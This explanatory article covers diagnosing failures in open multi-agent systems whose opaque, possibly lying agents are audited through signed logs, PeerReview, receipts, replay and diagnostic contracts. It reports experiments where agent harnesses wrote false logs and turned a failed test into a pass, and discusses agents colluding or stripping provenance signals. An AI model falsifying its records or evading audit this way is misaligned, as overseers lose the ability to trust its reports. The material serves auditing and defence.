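# Diagnosing failures in open multi-agent systems when agents are black boxes that may lie

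## What diagnosis means when agents are closed and may lie

Fault diagnosis in a multi-agent system means finding which agent, or which link between agents, made a shared task go wrong. An agent here is a program that acts on someone's behalf by reading messages, making decisions, and sending messages or taking actions in response. Many agents now run on large language models. Diagnosis is hardest when the agents have different owners, because the diagnoser (the person or program looking for the source of the failure) cannot inspect an agent's internals, and the agent that caused the failure may give a false account of what it did.

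Suppose buyer A orders 100 units through broker B. B passes the order to supplier C, C hands the goods to carrier D, and inspector E counts them at the handover. A receives only 60 units. C says it handed over 100, D says it received 60, and E says it counted 100. Each agent belongs to a different company, and A's owner wants to know where the other 40 units went and which companies to avoid next time.

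### Open systems and black-box agents

The five agents form an open multi-agent system because they have different makers or owners, they may join or leave, and no one controls them all. In *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Klein and Dellarocas (2000) contrasted this with closed systems, where one authority develops and runs both the agents and their infrastructure. They expected three kinds of trouble in open systems. First, hosts fail, and messages arrive late, garbled or not at all. Second, some agents break the rules, through bugs or malice, and commerce gives them a motive for fraud. Third, agents that all follow the rules can still produce a bad result together, as when long, unimportant jobs tie up every subcontractor just before an urgent job arrives. No agent is at fault in this third kind of failure, so a diagnoser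 who insists on finding a faulty agent will accuse one wrongly.

Klein and Dellarocas treated every agent in an open system as a black box. Outsiders can observe such an agent's messages and actions but not its internal state or reasoning. This analytical assumption has since become a design principle. A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different vendors find one another and delegate tasks, has "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate based on declared capabilities and exchanged information and need not share their thoughts, plans or tools. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), support grew from a little over 50 organisations in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports production use in supply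 chains, and shopping and merchant agents that use the protocol through to order fulfilment, so A's order, though invented, is realistic.

Opacity also limits what anyone can check afterwards. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) describes moving three specialist agents in a company assistant behind the A2A protocol. Schifter found that the protocol carries too little provenance (information about where an answer came from) for a second person to verify the answer.

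### Failure, fault and blame

A failure is a visible breakdown of the joint task or of a rule the agents agreed on, such as 60 units arriving instead of 100. A fault is the defect or act, in an agent or between agents, that causes the failure. These terms come from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an error between the two. It defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. "Hypothesized" fits black-box agents because the diagnoser sees the short delivery and has to infer the rest.

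A fault and the failure it causes can also occur in different agents. If C hands over too little, C's failure reaches D as a fault from outside, and D's delivery falls short even though D did everything it had agreed to do. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise stress in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of language-model agents working in teams, that errors often surface well after the step that introduced them. Some errors never surface. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, examined 72 controlled violations of the rule by which a team of language-model agents decides what evidence to accept, and in 43 of them the team still gave the right answer. So a correct delivery would not have shown that C, D and E were all sound.

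A faulty agent is one that departs from its agreed behaviour, whether by error or on purpose, so D can be faulty without being dishonest. To judge D's character from a short delivery, we must answer several separate questions, which the single word "diagnosis" makes easy to overlook.

A can detect the failure with one count. *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) gives the general form of diagnosis. The diagnoser announces a failure when a system's output contradicts the output that a model of the system predicts, then locates the source by using the model to deduce which components could account for the contradiction. Explaining the failure takes more than naming D. D's driver may have left pallets on the dock, D's software may have split the load and lost half of the booking, or D may have sold forty units on the side. Language-model researchers group these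 questions under the name failure attribution, which Qi and colleagues define as establishing who introduced the failure, where it originated and why it brought the system down.

Blame is a separate question, which depends on what an agent's owner had promised, what the owner could have foreseen, and whether anyone meant harm. Avižienis and colleagues remark that when incompetence causes serious loss, a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to decide whether there was malpractice. For example, a diagnoser may correctly conclude that the units vanished in D's custody, but the contract may still make C bear the loss because C packed them badly.

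Recovery does not have to wait for a diagnosis. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, built a monitor for teams of simulated helicopter pilots that kept detection, diagnosis and recovery as separate processes, though recovery relied on the diagnosis. A, however, can reorder forty units today and investigate tomorrow. Without a diagnosis, it cannot choose a safer carrier or know whether the carrier was the problem.

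### Crashes, mistakes, lies and collusion

How an agent is faulty decides what happens to the evidence.

A crash leaves a gap in the record but adds nothing false to it. Avižienis and colleagues call it a silent failure when an agent delivers nothing at all, and the cause of such a failure is hard to determine. Had D sent no receipt, D might have died or been slow, or the receipt might have been lost. Klein and Dellarocas give similar causes for a late task, where the subcontractor died, the message with the results got lost, or nobody with the right skills could be found. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a framework that tests explanations of agent failures by building new tasks, a missing report may mean that the computation was hard or that the agent stopped before saving its result. Han's rule is that a missing record does not show that nothing happened.

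An agent can make an honest error in its work and still report accurately what it did. Suppose C's packing software drops a line, so C hands over 60 units and reports 60. The task has failed, but the diagnoser only has to read C's report to find where.

A sincere but false report does more damage. Suppose E's job is to count the units, but it reads "100" off C's packing list and mistakes that for a count. E has grounds for its report and will repeat it consistently. Questions designed to catch evasion won't work, because E isn't evading anything. Only a source that doesn't depend on the packing list can expose the mistake.

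A lie is a report that the agent has grounds to know is false. This definition depends on what information the agent had and doesn't require it to feel or intend anything, so it can apply to a program. Suppose D collects 100 units, diverts 40 and reports 60. D could have sent the same message after miscounting. The report is a lie if D's own scanner had shown 100, but outsiders can't check that unless one of them holds a copy of the scanner's record. D can also choose a figure that fits other evidence. Here, A will count 60 units on arrival, which matches D's report. Or D can tell A one thing and its insurer another. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that look different to different users inconsistent, or Byzantine. Each user's record may look fine alone, and the problem shows only when users compare records.

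Collusion is coordination between faulty agents, in their actions or their reports, to mislead the diagnoser. If C packs 60 units and pays E to certify 100, E's agreement looks like confirmation but is no evidence that C packed 100. C and E may also agree without any arrangement, because both took the figure 100 from B's order. In either case, the diagnoser sees two matching reports. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share a cause and generally produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart.

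### Two explanations for one short delivery

Let *q* be the number of units handed over between C and D. Assume for now that no message got garbled, that C, D and E all mean the same handover and the same unit, and that a sound agent reports correctly. A faulty agent may report anything, including the truth. C and E report that *q* is 100, and D reports 60.

| Units at the handover | False statements | Agents that must be faulty | The missing 40 units |
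|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | D's | D | disappeared after the handover |
| 60 | C's and E's | C and E | never reached D |

Any other value of *q* would make all three statements false. There are eight ways to sort C, D and E into sound and faulty, and the statements rule out three: all are sound, only C is faulty, or only E is faulty. In the remaining five, the faulty agents are D alone, C and E, C and D, D and E, or all three. D can be faulty together with just C or just E because a faulty agent can still give a true count.

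If at most one agent is faulty, only one possibility remains, and in it D is faulty. If up to two can be faulty, four possibilities remain, and in one of them D did nothing wrong. Under Han's definitions, a violation is supported when every complete run that fits the records contains it, ruled out when no such run does, and unknown otherwise. The charge that D is faulty is therefore supported under a limit of one faulty agent and unknown under a limit of two. The verdict depends on the assumed limit, and none of the three statements provides evidence about how many agents can be faulty.

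Two witnesses outweigh one if their errors are independent. Suppose each agent gives a false count one time in twenty, independently of the others. Then C and E are both wrong one time in 400, and give the same wrong figure even less often, so D is much more likely to be the one that is wrong. But if E copies C's packing list, E is wrong whenever C is, which happens one time in twenty. D is wrong just as often, so the false count is as likely to be C's as D's. A's own count matches D's figure but doesn't help decide between them, because 60 units reach A whether D lost forty or never had them.

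*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) describes the same ambiguity in computers whose units test one another. A test result is reliable only if the unit doing the testing is sound. In the paper's five-unit example, the same set of results could come from one faulty unit or from two. Its guarantees are therefore stated for a fixed maximum number of faults.

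### What the diagnoser has to work with

Evidence about a black-box agent comes from its observed behaviour, its peers' testimony and its self-reports, which are its statements about its own actions, state or faults. The sixty units on A's dock are observed behaviour. E's count is a peer's testimony about C and D. The statements by C and D are self-reports, but each is also testimony against the other, because C cannot have handed over 100 units if D received 60. This gives both a stake in the answer, and E was there because it was supposed to be neutral.

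An agent can learn from what its peers do, even if they tell it nothing. Kaminka and Tambe give the example of a driver who cannot see an obstacle but sees another car swerve, and infers that something is in the road. Their pilots mostly inferred their teammates' plans by watching them, because radio traffic in a hostile area is risky. The pilots compared themselves only with teammates, because hostile agents might deceive them on purpose. A has no teammates it can trust not to deceive it. It can still learn from what C and E do, but it has to consider that either might be acting to mislead it.

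A can safely assume that it knows what the contract required, that its own counts are reliable, and that two contradictory statements about the same event cannot both be true. Before anyone accuses D, it is worth checking that the statements do concern the same event, because D may count at its depot while C and E count at C's gate.

The diagnoser needs a reason from outside the agents' statements to make any other assumption. It may not assume that it knows how an agent works inside. Klein and Dellarocas doubted that model-based diagnosis would carry over to open systems because it requires a complete model of behaviour, and the behaviour of a stranger's agent is in principle unknowable beforehand. The alternative they considered, a tree of possible causes drawn up in advance, avoids the model but requires a great deal of knowledge at the start. The diagnoser also may not assume that agents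 are cooperative, that a liar lies every time, that agreeing witnesses are independent, or that only one agent is faulty. A might come to believe that E is independent by learning who pays E and what instrument E counts with, but not from the figure E reports.

Avižienis and colleagues explain that when such assumptions are wrong, protection designed for one set of faults stops working. Components may fail in ways the designers had not assumed, or fail together when the designers expected separate failures. Assuming the worst covers more cases, but it requires more complicated machinery and more redundancy, which for A would mean more inspectors. They warn that the added complexity can make a system less dependable overall.

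### A short history

Preparata and colleagues presented their model in a 1966 report that became a journal article in 1967, and Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal called it classic in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (1994). Its units were pieces of hardware, which could give wrong answers but had no incentive to. Agent researchers took up the problem in the late 1990s. In 1996 Hägg proposed sentinels, separate agents that watch a system and intervene when something goes wrong. Two years later Kaminka and Tambe introduced social diagnosis, which uses other agents as sources of information about why a team is no longer coordinated, and Klein and Dellarocas moved exception handling out of the agents and into shared services. Model-based work on agent teams continued for two decades, as the survey by Kalech and Natan records. Since 2025 researchers have returned to the problem with language-model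 agents, searching their long written traces for the agent and step responsible for a failure. Qi and colleagues find that most of the resulting methods still assume a single cause with a single effect. In the example of A's order, that assumption would lead to blaming D before anyone checked where E got its number.

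## Keeping records that the agents cannot rewrite

A's owner might begin by asking C and D for their logs. C's log records 100 units leaving its gate, and D's records 60 units entering its truck. Both logs look complete, but the owner has learned nothing new, because an agent that gives a false count in a message can write the same count in its log. A log helps settle the dispute only if someone other than its writer holds evidence that the writer cannot change. The parties have to arrange this before the order goes out, because D has no reason to sign for the 40 missing units afterward.

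### Why a suspect's log is only another report

A language-model agent's log usually comes from its harness, the code that passes messages to the model and runs tools for it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three keep a log that the software can only add to, but the same software writes it. The other thirteen have no such log.

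The easiest safeguard to add is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous entry's fingerprint, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. To test whether this makes a log true, Dai and colleagues made the harness of aider, a coding assistant, write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because it can only establish that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it.

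Logs also lose content when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, it rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved logs were missing calls that the model had made, with no sign of the gap. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also had to deal with deliberately falsified transcripts.

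Even careful readers often miss alterations to a log. Three language models read the harnesses' logs and named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. Dai and colleagues then altered one item in each of 115 logs. Two of the models noticed 49% of the alterations. The third noticed 85%, but it also called 42% of the untouched logs altered. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37%. A's owner could therefore draw the right conclusion from D's log without being able to tell whether the log was genuine.

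### What to record, and who should write it

To investigate the order, A needs every message with its sender, recipient and place in the sequence, as well as the readings and tool results that each agent acted on. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a record-keeping and auditing system for fleets of robots, also requires each message to refer to the earlier messages it acts on and to state what change its sender undertakes to bring about. The sender signs all of this with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who wrote it. If E's certificate refers to C's packing list, A can see that E's figure of 100 may not be an independent count. E could leave the reference out, but it would then have signed an incomplete account.

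Something other than the agent should also record the agent's activity. Dai and colleagues used a separate process to log the harness's traffic with the model and its actions on the surrounding computer, neither of which the harness can avoid. They compared this record with the harness's own log to find events the harness had left out or made up. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

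Both logging points mattered. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result. The ledger of actions held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had one. The order has the same weakness, because every message between C, D and E could contain the same false figure, and only a count at the gate could contradict it.

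This arrangement relies on whoever operates the logging process. Dai and colleagues could check the operator's ledger against the model provider's own copies, which matched it for all 708 calls in one set of runs. But in an open system, nobody has the authority to put a logging process around both C and D. C and D can instead collect each other's signatures.

### How PeerReview works

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system on exchanged signatures for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Every computer, or agent in the present case, keeps its own log of the messages it sends and receives. Entry number *k* has a sequence number *sₖ*, a type *tₖ* such as "send" or "receive", and content *cₖ*. The agent computes a fingerprint for the entry:

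*hₖ* = H(*hₖ₋₁* ‖ *sₖ* ‖ *tₖ* ‖ H(*cₖ*))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Because *hₖ* depends on *hₖ₋₁*, changing any entry in the log changes the latest fingerprint. This alone wouldn't stop D, which could rewrite its log and recompute every fingerprint.

PeerReview prevents this by making agents exchange signed fingerprints of their logs with each message and acknowledgement. When C sends D a message, C first logs it, then attaches a signed statement that its entry *sₖ* has the fingerprint *hₖ*. D checks the signature, logs the message with C's signed fingerprint, and returns an acknowledgement with its own signed fingerprint. C now holds D's signature on everything in D's log so far. If D later deletes the entry for C's message, it can no longer produce a log that matches what it signed. D also can't invent a message from C, because the entry would lack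 C's signature.

D might instead keep two logs, one to show A and one to show its insurer. PeerReview therefore gives every agent a set of auditing peers, which the paper calls witnesses. Whoever receives a signed fingerprint from D forwards it to D's auditing peers. They take the earliest and latest fingerprints they hold and ask D for every entry in between. If D has kept a single log, all the other fingerprints lie on the chain connecting these two. Otherwise, at least one will not fit, and D's signatures prove that it kept more than one log. The peers also search D's log for fingerprints that other agents signed and forward them to those agents' auditing peers, in case D was hiding them for an accomplice.

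The auditing peers then check D's behaviour by replaying it on a reference implementation, a copy of the software D is supposed to be using. They load a saved state from D's log, feed in the inputs D recorded, and compare the outputs with the ones D sent. A difference shows that D departed from its software, and anyone can repeat the replay to confirm it.

Auditing peers have nothing to replay when an agent refuses to answer them. They cannot tell refusal from a slow network, so they mark the agent as suspected and lift the suspicion if it answers. They mark an agent as exposed only when they have proof of misbehavior, and that label is permanent. Other agents collect the unanswered challenges and the proofs from the auditing peers, so all correct agents eventually reach the same view.

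Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a peer-to-peer email service. Three computers held all the live copies of an object, but when another computer requested it, they replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the computer that had stored the object was by then offline and never communicated with the requester.

### What PeerReview guarantees, misses and costs

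The accuracy guarantee is that correct agents never expose a correct agent and never suspect one permanently. The completeness guarantee has two parts. First, if an agent never acknowledges a correct agent's message, every correct agent eventually suspects that agent permanently. Second, if an agent breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct agent, directly or through any number of intermediate messages, every correct agent eventually exposes or permanently suspects either the agent responsible or a faulty agent that passed on the effects. An investigation may therefore identify a faulty intermediary before it identifies the agent that started the problem.

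These guarantees require that nobody can forge a correct agent's signature and that messages between correct agents eventually arrive. Completeness also requires that every faulty agent has at least one correct auditing peer. If all of D's auditing peers are faulty, PeerReview may miss what D did, but it still won't falsely accuse C.

PeerReview detects only faults that show up in messages, so it misses false input from the outside world, which is the most important gap for A. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log can be intact and its software working as designed. An investigator needs another station nearby or a satellite image to catch the error. The number of units on a pallet is the same kind of input. D can't deny a message it acknowledged, but it can enter 60 in its log when 100 units are in its truck, and the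 replay will match the log.

Colluding agents can also hide evidence from PeerReview. If C sends E an incriminating message and E neither reports it nor changes its behaviour towards anyone else, no correct agent can learn of the message. PeerReview also does not flag conduct that the rules permit. If the contract sets no deadline for the second half of a split load, D may keep forty units in a depot indefinitely without being faulty.

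PeerReview's overhead is modest for a group of five companies. Signing and checking added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and reply on 2007 hardware, which matters on a fast local network but little across the internet. In the email service, five auditing peers per computer raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. Replay also takes processing power. File servers that each audited two others dropped to about a third of their normal throughput, though they could postpone audits until quiet periods. If PeerReview must catch every detectable fault, traffic per computer grows with the square of the network's size. With a tenth of the computers faulty, Haeberlen and colleagues estimated a limit of about 130 computers on home broadband. If users accept a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault at two points in the design,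 the estimate rises above 10,000.

More recent measurements suggest that keeping such records doesn't slow language-model agents much either. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a layer that intercepts each action before it happens and writes a tamper-evident record.

### The handover with and without a receipt

Without a receipt, A cannot rule out any of the five possible sets of faulty agents, including the one in which only C and E are faulty.

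An acknowledgement of the kind PeerReview collects confirms only that a message arrived. If C sends D a dispatch note for 100 units and D acknowledges it, D hasn't confirmed anything about the pallets themselves. The contract must therefore also require D to send a signed message stating its own count before the truck leaves.

| What C can produce | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
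| D's signature for 100 units | D has contradicted itself, so D is faulty | Whether D lost the units or signed without counting |
| D's signature for 60 units | C knew of the dispute at the gate | Which count was right |
| No receipt | Nothing about the count | All five possibilities |

A learns the most from the signature for 100. A sound agent reports correctly, and D has now given two figures for the same handover, so D can't be sound. This eliminates the case in which only C and E are faulty. D is faulty in all four remaining cases, and A can conclude this without assuming a limit on the number of faulty agents. A can also conclude that the units disappeared after the handover unless C, D and E are all faulty. That last case is plausible, though. If D's driver signs for whatever quantity is on the packing list, and E copies the same list, then one mistake by C produces three matching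 figures.

If D signed for 60, the receipt shows that C and D disagreed before the truck left, when someone could still have recounted the pallets, though it can't show whose count was correct. C then has to explain why it let the truck go. If the contract allows C to release goods only after getting a signed receipt and C has none, C broke that rule whatever D did afterwards.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a general version of such receipts, called Sello. The service that receives an agent's request signs a record of what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. C's owner could then recover D's receipt even if C's agent had lost or hidden it. The log also adds its own timestamp, so if D's signing key is stolen, D cannot backdate a receipt to before the theft.

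Figuera acknowledges three weaknesses. An agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them, services can collude with an agent's operator to fabricate receipts, and most services have no reason to issue them. The last weakness is easier to overcome in a physical handover than on the internet, because C can keep the goods until D signs.

### Why replay is hard with language models

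Replay works only if D's software always produces the same output from the same state and inputs. PeerReview handles ordinary randomness by recording the random number generator's seed, and clocks by recording the time. Language models also vary because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and therefore the text that follows. The same model can thus give different answers to the same prompt even with identical settings, according to *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models repeatable. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines that names varying server load as the main reason hosted models are unpredictable.

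A provider can force the arithmetic into a fixed order, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for running models, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version by Thinking Machines. Recording more about each run may slow it less. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference programs give exactly reproducible outputs without the settings that cause the slowdown, if the auditor knows enough about the original run and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya also reproduced results from several types of Nvidia chip by emulating them in software. The difficulty therefore comes less from true randomness than from missing information, which D's model provider would have to record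 and release.

Other checks accept approximate matches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), this comparison could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has providers prove how far their answers lie from those of the model they claim to run, and looks for a pattern over many requests. These methods are good at catching a provider that misrepresents which model it runs, but A's question is about one message concerning one delivery, and a pattern over many requests is little help in answering it.

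More fundamentally, replay needs a trustworthy copy of D's software, which D's owner has no obligation to supply. Even if the owner did supply a copy, D might have been built to divert goods. The replay would then match D's log exactly and show only that D had behaved as its owner designed it to.

Auditors do not need a copy if they can check the log against a written rule. Haeberlen and colleagues mention this option for systems with formal specifications, and Du and Chen develop it for agents. They define a duty, such as "deliver as many units as you signed for", as a test that a computer can run on an agent's own signed messages and the inputs it received. Under their system, an agent is culpable only if its own signed conduct fails such a test and contributed to the harm.

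This protects agents from being framed by an attacker who makes them a cause of a failure. Suppose C leaves items out of an order only when D has confirmed the pickup. Without D's confirmation the order would have been complete, so D is one of the causes, and every message carries a valid signature. Du and Chen ran attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The attackers made a rule-following agent a cause every time, and the system never found that agent culpable.

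The drawback of this protection is that E may follow every rule it agreed to and still certify a wrong count. Du and Chen prove that if rule-following agents can make honest mistakes, no test that uses only the record can clear all of these agents and also catch every wrong output that led to harm.

### Reaching a verdict when records are missing

A will rarely have all the records it wants, so it needs to know what it can conclude from the ones it has. Han proposes a "diagnostic contract" that defines what counts as a violation and lists the records that can establish one. The list specifies which records have authority over the event and when they are complete. For instance, a public transcript has no authority over what an agent received in private.

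Under one rule, D must deliver as many units as it signed for. The relevant records are D's signed receipt for 100, A's count of 60, and A's confirmation that its delivery log is complete and contains no later shipment. Every possible history that fits these records breaks the rule, so the verdict is "supported". If A had counted 100, no possible history that fits the records would break the rule, and the verdict would be "ruled out". If the receipt disappears, D might have signed for 100 or for 60, so some possible histories break the rule and others don't, and the verdict becomes "unknown". It also becomes "unknown" if A can't vouch for its delivery log, since a later shipment might have arrived.

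Losing a record does not turn "supported" into "ruled out" in either case, and Han proves that this holds in general. Let *W* be the set of histories that fit the full records, and *W′* the set that fit after someone deletes a few. Deleting records cannot exclude any history, so *W′* contains all of *W*. If every history in *W′* breaks the rule, or none does, the same is therefore true of *W*. This means that a definite verdict from the reduced records is the one the full records would have given. The proof needs *W* to contain at least one history, which Han ensures by first checking that the records do not contradict one another.

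The proof covers only deletion. The verdict can reverse if D replaces its receipt for 100 with a forged one for 60. It can also reverse if D deletes an entry but still presents its log as complete, because A would then treat the gap as proof that nothing happened. Signatures prevent the forgery, and a fingerprint that D gave to someone else reveals the gap. So Han's verdicts depend on the kind of record-keeping that PeerReview provides.

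Du and Chen obtain a similar result for degrees of responsibility, which they report as a range. Deleting evidence can widen the range but can't clear the culprit, and in 450 simulated deletions the range always contained the true value. When they forged entries in unsigned logs, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. With signed logs, the verdict did not change. Neither kind of log captures coordination outside the recorded channel. When 31% of the coordination moved off that channel, the audit missed about 0.16 of the responsibility.

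Han tested the contracts on small teams of language-model agents, in which some agents supplied reports, one combined them and one submitted the result. He froze each run just before a chosen step and continued it three times: unchanged, with one mechanism broken, and with that mechanism restored. A broken admission step might count two copies of one news story as independent sources. The 72 violations mentioned earlier were all broken admission steps. In 43 of those runs the team still answered correctly, which probably understates how often such a violation stays hidden, because most of the other 29 failed by reaching a length limit. With a higher limit, 58 of the 72 answered correctly.

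A language model with a general prompt identified 63% of the broken mechanisms from the frameworks' internal records, but only 26% from what the agents said publicly. Public outputs revealed almost nothing except rejected actions. A's investigator starts with public outputs and will probably get nothing more unless a contract obliges C and D to disclose it.

Better records didn't stop the model from drawing conclusions without enough evidence. When Han deleted the decisive records, the model with the general prompt gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where "unknown" was correct. A prompt that spelled out the contracts reduced this to 53 of 533 usable answers. But that prompt produced no usable answer in over a fifth of all cases, and Han classes the comparison as inconclusive under the criteria he set in advance.

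The improvement also carried over poorly to a workflow that other developers had built. On Han's own tasks, the contract-based prompt's verdict stayed the same in all 287 usable comparisons when irrelevant records were removed. On the other developers' workflow, it stayed the same in only 13 of 28. The model still answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where the decisive record was missing. The comparisons on this workflow come from only ten tasks, so they show that the method can fail on a new system but are too few to estimate how often.

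The contracts are also limited by what existing records contain. Han applied them to 156 published traces of multi-agent runs and could not establish a violation in any of them. In 147 traces, the verdict was unknown because the developers had not recorded the information the contracts require.

### Provenance embedded in text

Sometimes the logs are gone and only a text remains. B might paste statements from C, D and E into one summary for A without saying who wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the authorship. A language model chooses each token from a list of weighted options. The method gives every agent a secret key that slightly shifts these weights in a pattern that depends on the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice the shifts, but an auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of text against each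 key and look for where the best match changes from one agent to another.

With four to six agents in three different communication patterns, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone stayed below 33%. The embedded signal did not significantly affect the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics. Nian and colleagues also had a model identify the agent responsible in transcripts of failed runs. It succeeded in 33% to 54% of cases with the agents' names intact, in at most 4% with the names removed, and in 21% to 25% with the names removed but the signal present. The signal therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost by removing the names.

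The method requires each agent to apply its key honestly while generating text, so the agent needs control over its model's word choices. The auditor must also be trustworthy, because it checks the text with the same keys that the agents write with and could use them to produce text that appears to come from D. A digital signature avoids this problem because the key used to check signatures can't be used to create them.

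Ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. Nian and colleagues do not claim that their method withstands an agent that deliberately removes or forges the signal, and D could try to remove it by having another model rephrase its statement. The method also works best on stretches of 64 tokens and loses accuracy on shorter ones. "Received 60 units" is only a few tokens long, so C still needs D's signature to hold D to that figure.

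## Checking behaviour against agreed rules and against teammates

D's signature would prove what D said about the handover. To judge whether D did what it had agreed to do, A has to compare D's behaviour with a standard. The contract is one such standard, and A can apply it without knowing how D works inside. In a team, A can also compare D's behaviour with that of its teammates, because agents carrying out the same plan should act in ways that fit together.

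### Watching an auction for broken rules

The Contract Net protocol, which Smith and Davis published in 1978, is a set of rules for auctioning tasks. The contractor is an agent with a task it cannot or will not do itself. It requests bids from agents that a directory lists as having the right skills. Interested agents reply with bids that state, for instance, how long they would take. The contractor picks a winner, which does the work and returns the result. The winner may auction off parts of the work in turn. B could have hired C this way, and C could have hired D.

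Because the protocol fixes what should happen next, an observer who sees the messages can tell that a result is late without knowing anything about the agent that owes it. Klein and Dellarocas built their exception-handling services on this idea, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) describes how the services work. When an agent registers, it names the protocol it uses. The service looks up the known ways in which that protocol fails and creates sentinels, which watch the messages for symptoms of those failures and question other agents when the messages are not enough. A symptom triggers a search for the cause, and the service then applies its stored remedy for that cause. By 2000 the collection held more than 100 such strategies.

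An outside service has some advantages over agents that handle their own failures. Developers cannot foresee every failure their agent will meet, and no agent has the authority to cancel an unrelated agent's task. Some failures can also be detected only by looking across many agents. For example, long, unimportant tasks may occupy every subcontractor while more important ones wait. A sentinel can detect this without accusing any agent by comparing the average priority of the waiting tasks with that of the running ones.

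The search for a cause depends more on the agents themselves. Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, describe it as moving down a tree of possible causes by asking questions. For A's order, the tree would start from the short delivery and branch into B altering the order, C packing a load short and D losing a load. The obvious agents to ask at each branch are B, C and D. The tree also has to contain the true cause. Kalech (2007), in *Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that predefined lists of faults do not keep up as the number of possible interactions grows.

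### What the service did when agents died

Dellarocas and Klein tested their service on one fault, the death of an agent. The usual protection is a timeout, where the contractor asks for new bids if a result has not arrived by the promised deadline. This works badly when tasks are nested. If an agent at the bottom of a chain dies, its contractor is late, so the contractor's own client gives up and starts again, and this can repeat at every level up to the top. Meanwhile, the dead agent's subcontractors carry on with work that nobody will collect, and the directory keeps recommending the dead agent.

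The service instead checked periodically whether each working subcontractor was alive. When one had died, the service removed it from the directory and told its contractor to ask for new bids at once. It also created a stand-in that waited for a request for the orphaned work and then offered it, subtracting the time already spent from the estimate.

In the simulations, three contractors repeatedly announced large tasks. Each task needed a tree of up to 15 agents, in which every agent above the bottom level hired two others. Dellarocas and Klein varied the number of subcontractors (50 or 16) and the length of the tasks (long ones lasted ten times as long as short ones). Agents died at random, and replacements kept the population steady. Dellarocas and Klein compared completion times with those of an identical system in which no agents died.

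The service helped most with long tasks. Deaths raised the average completion time to between six and seven times the failure-free level when agents relied on timeouts, and to at most 1.6 to 2.2 times with the service. For short tasks, the service kept the average within 1% of the failure-free level when there were many subcontractors. When there were few, timeouts did slightly better, because the service's quick detection sent more contractors back to compete for them. Even then, the slowest task finished sooner with the service.

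These results provide good evidence about handling crashes but little about handling dishonest agents, because the simulated network was reliable and a dead agent never answered, so silence always meant that an agent had died. On a real network, silence could also mean a lost message. An answer shows only that the agent is running, so D could reply promptly to every poll while forty units sat in its depot.

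### Checks that depend on the suspect's word

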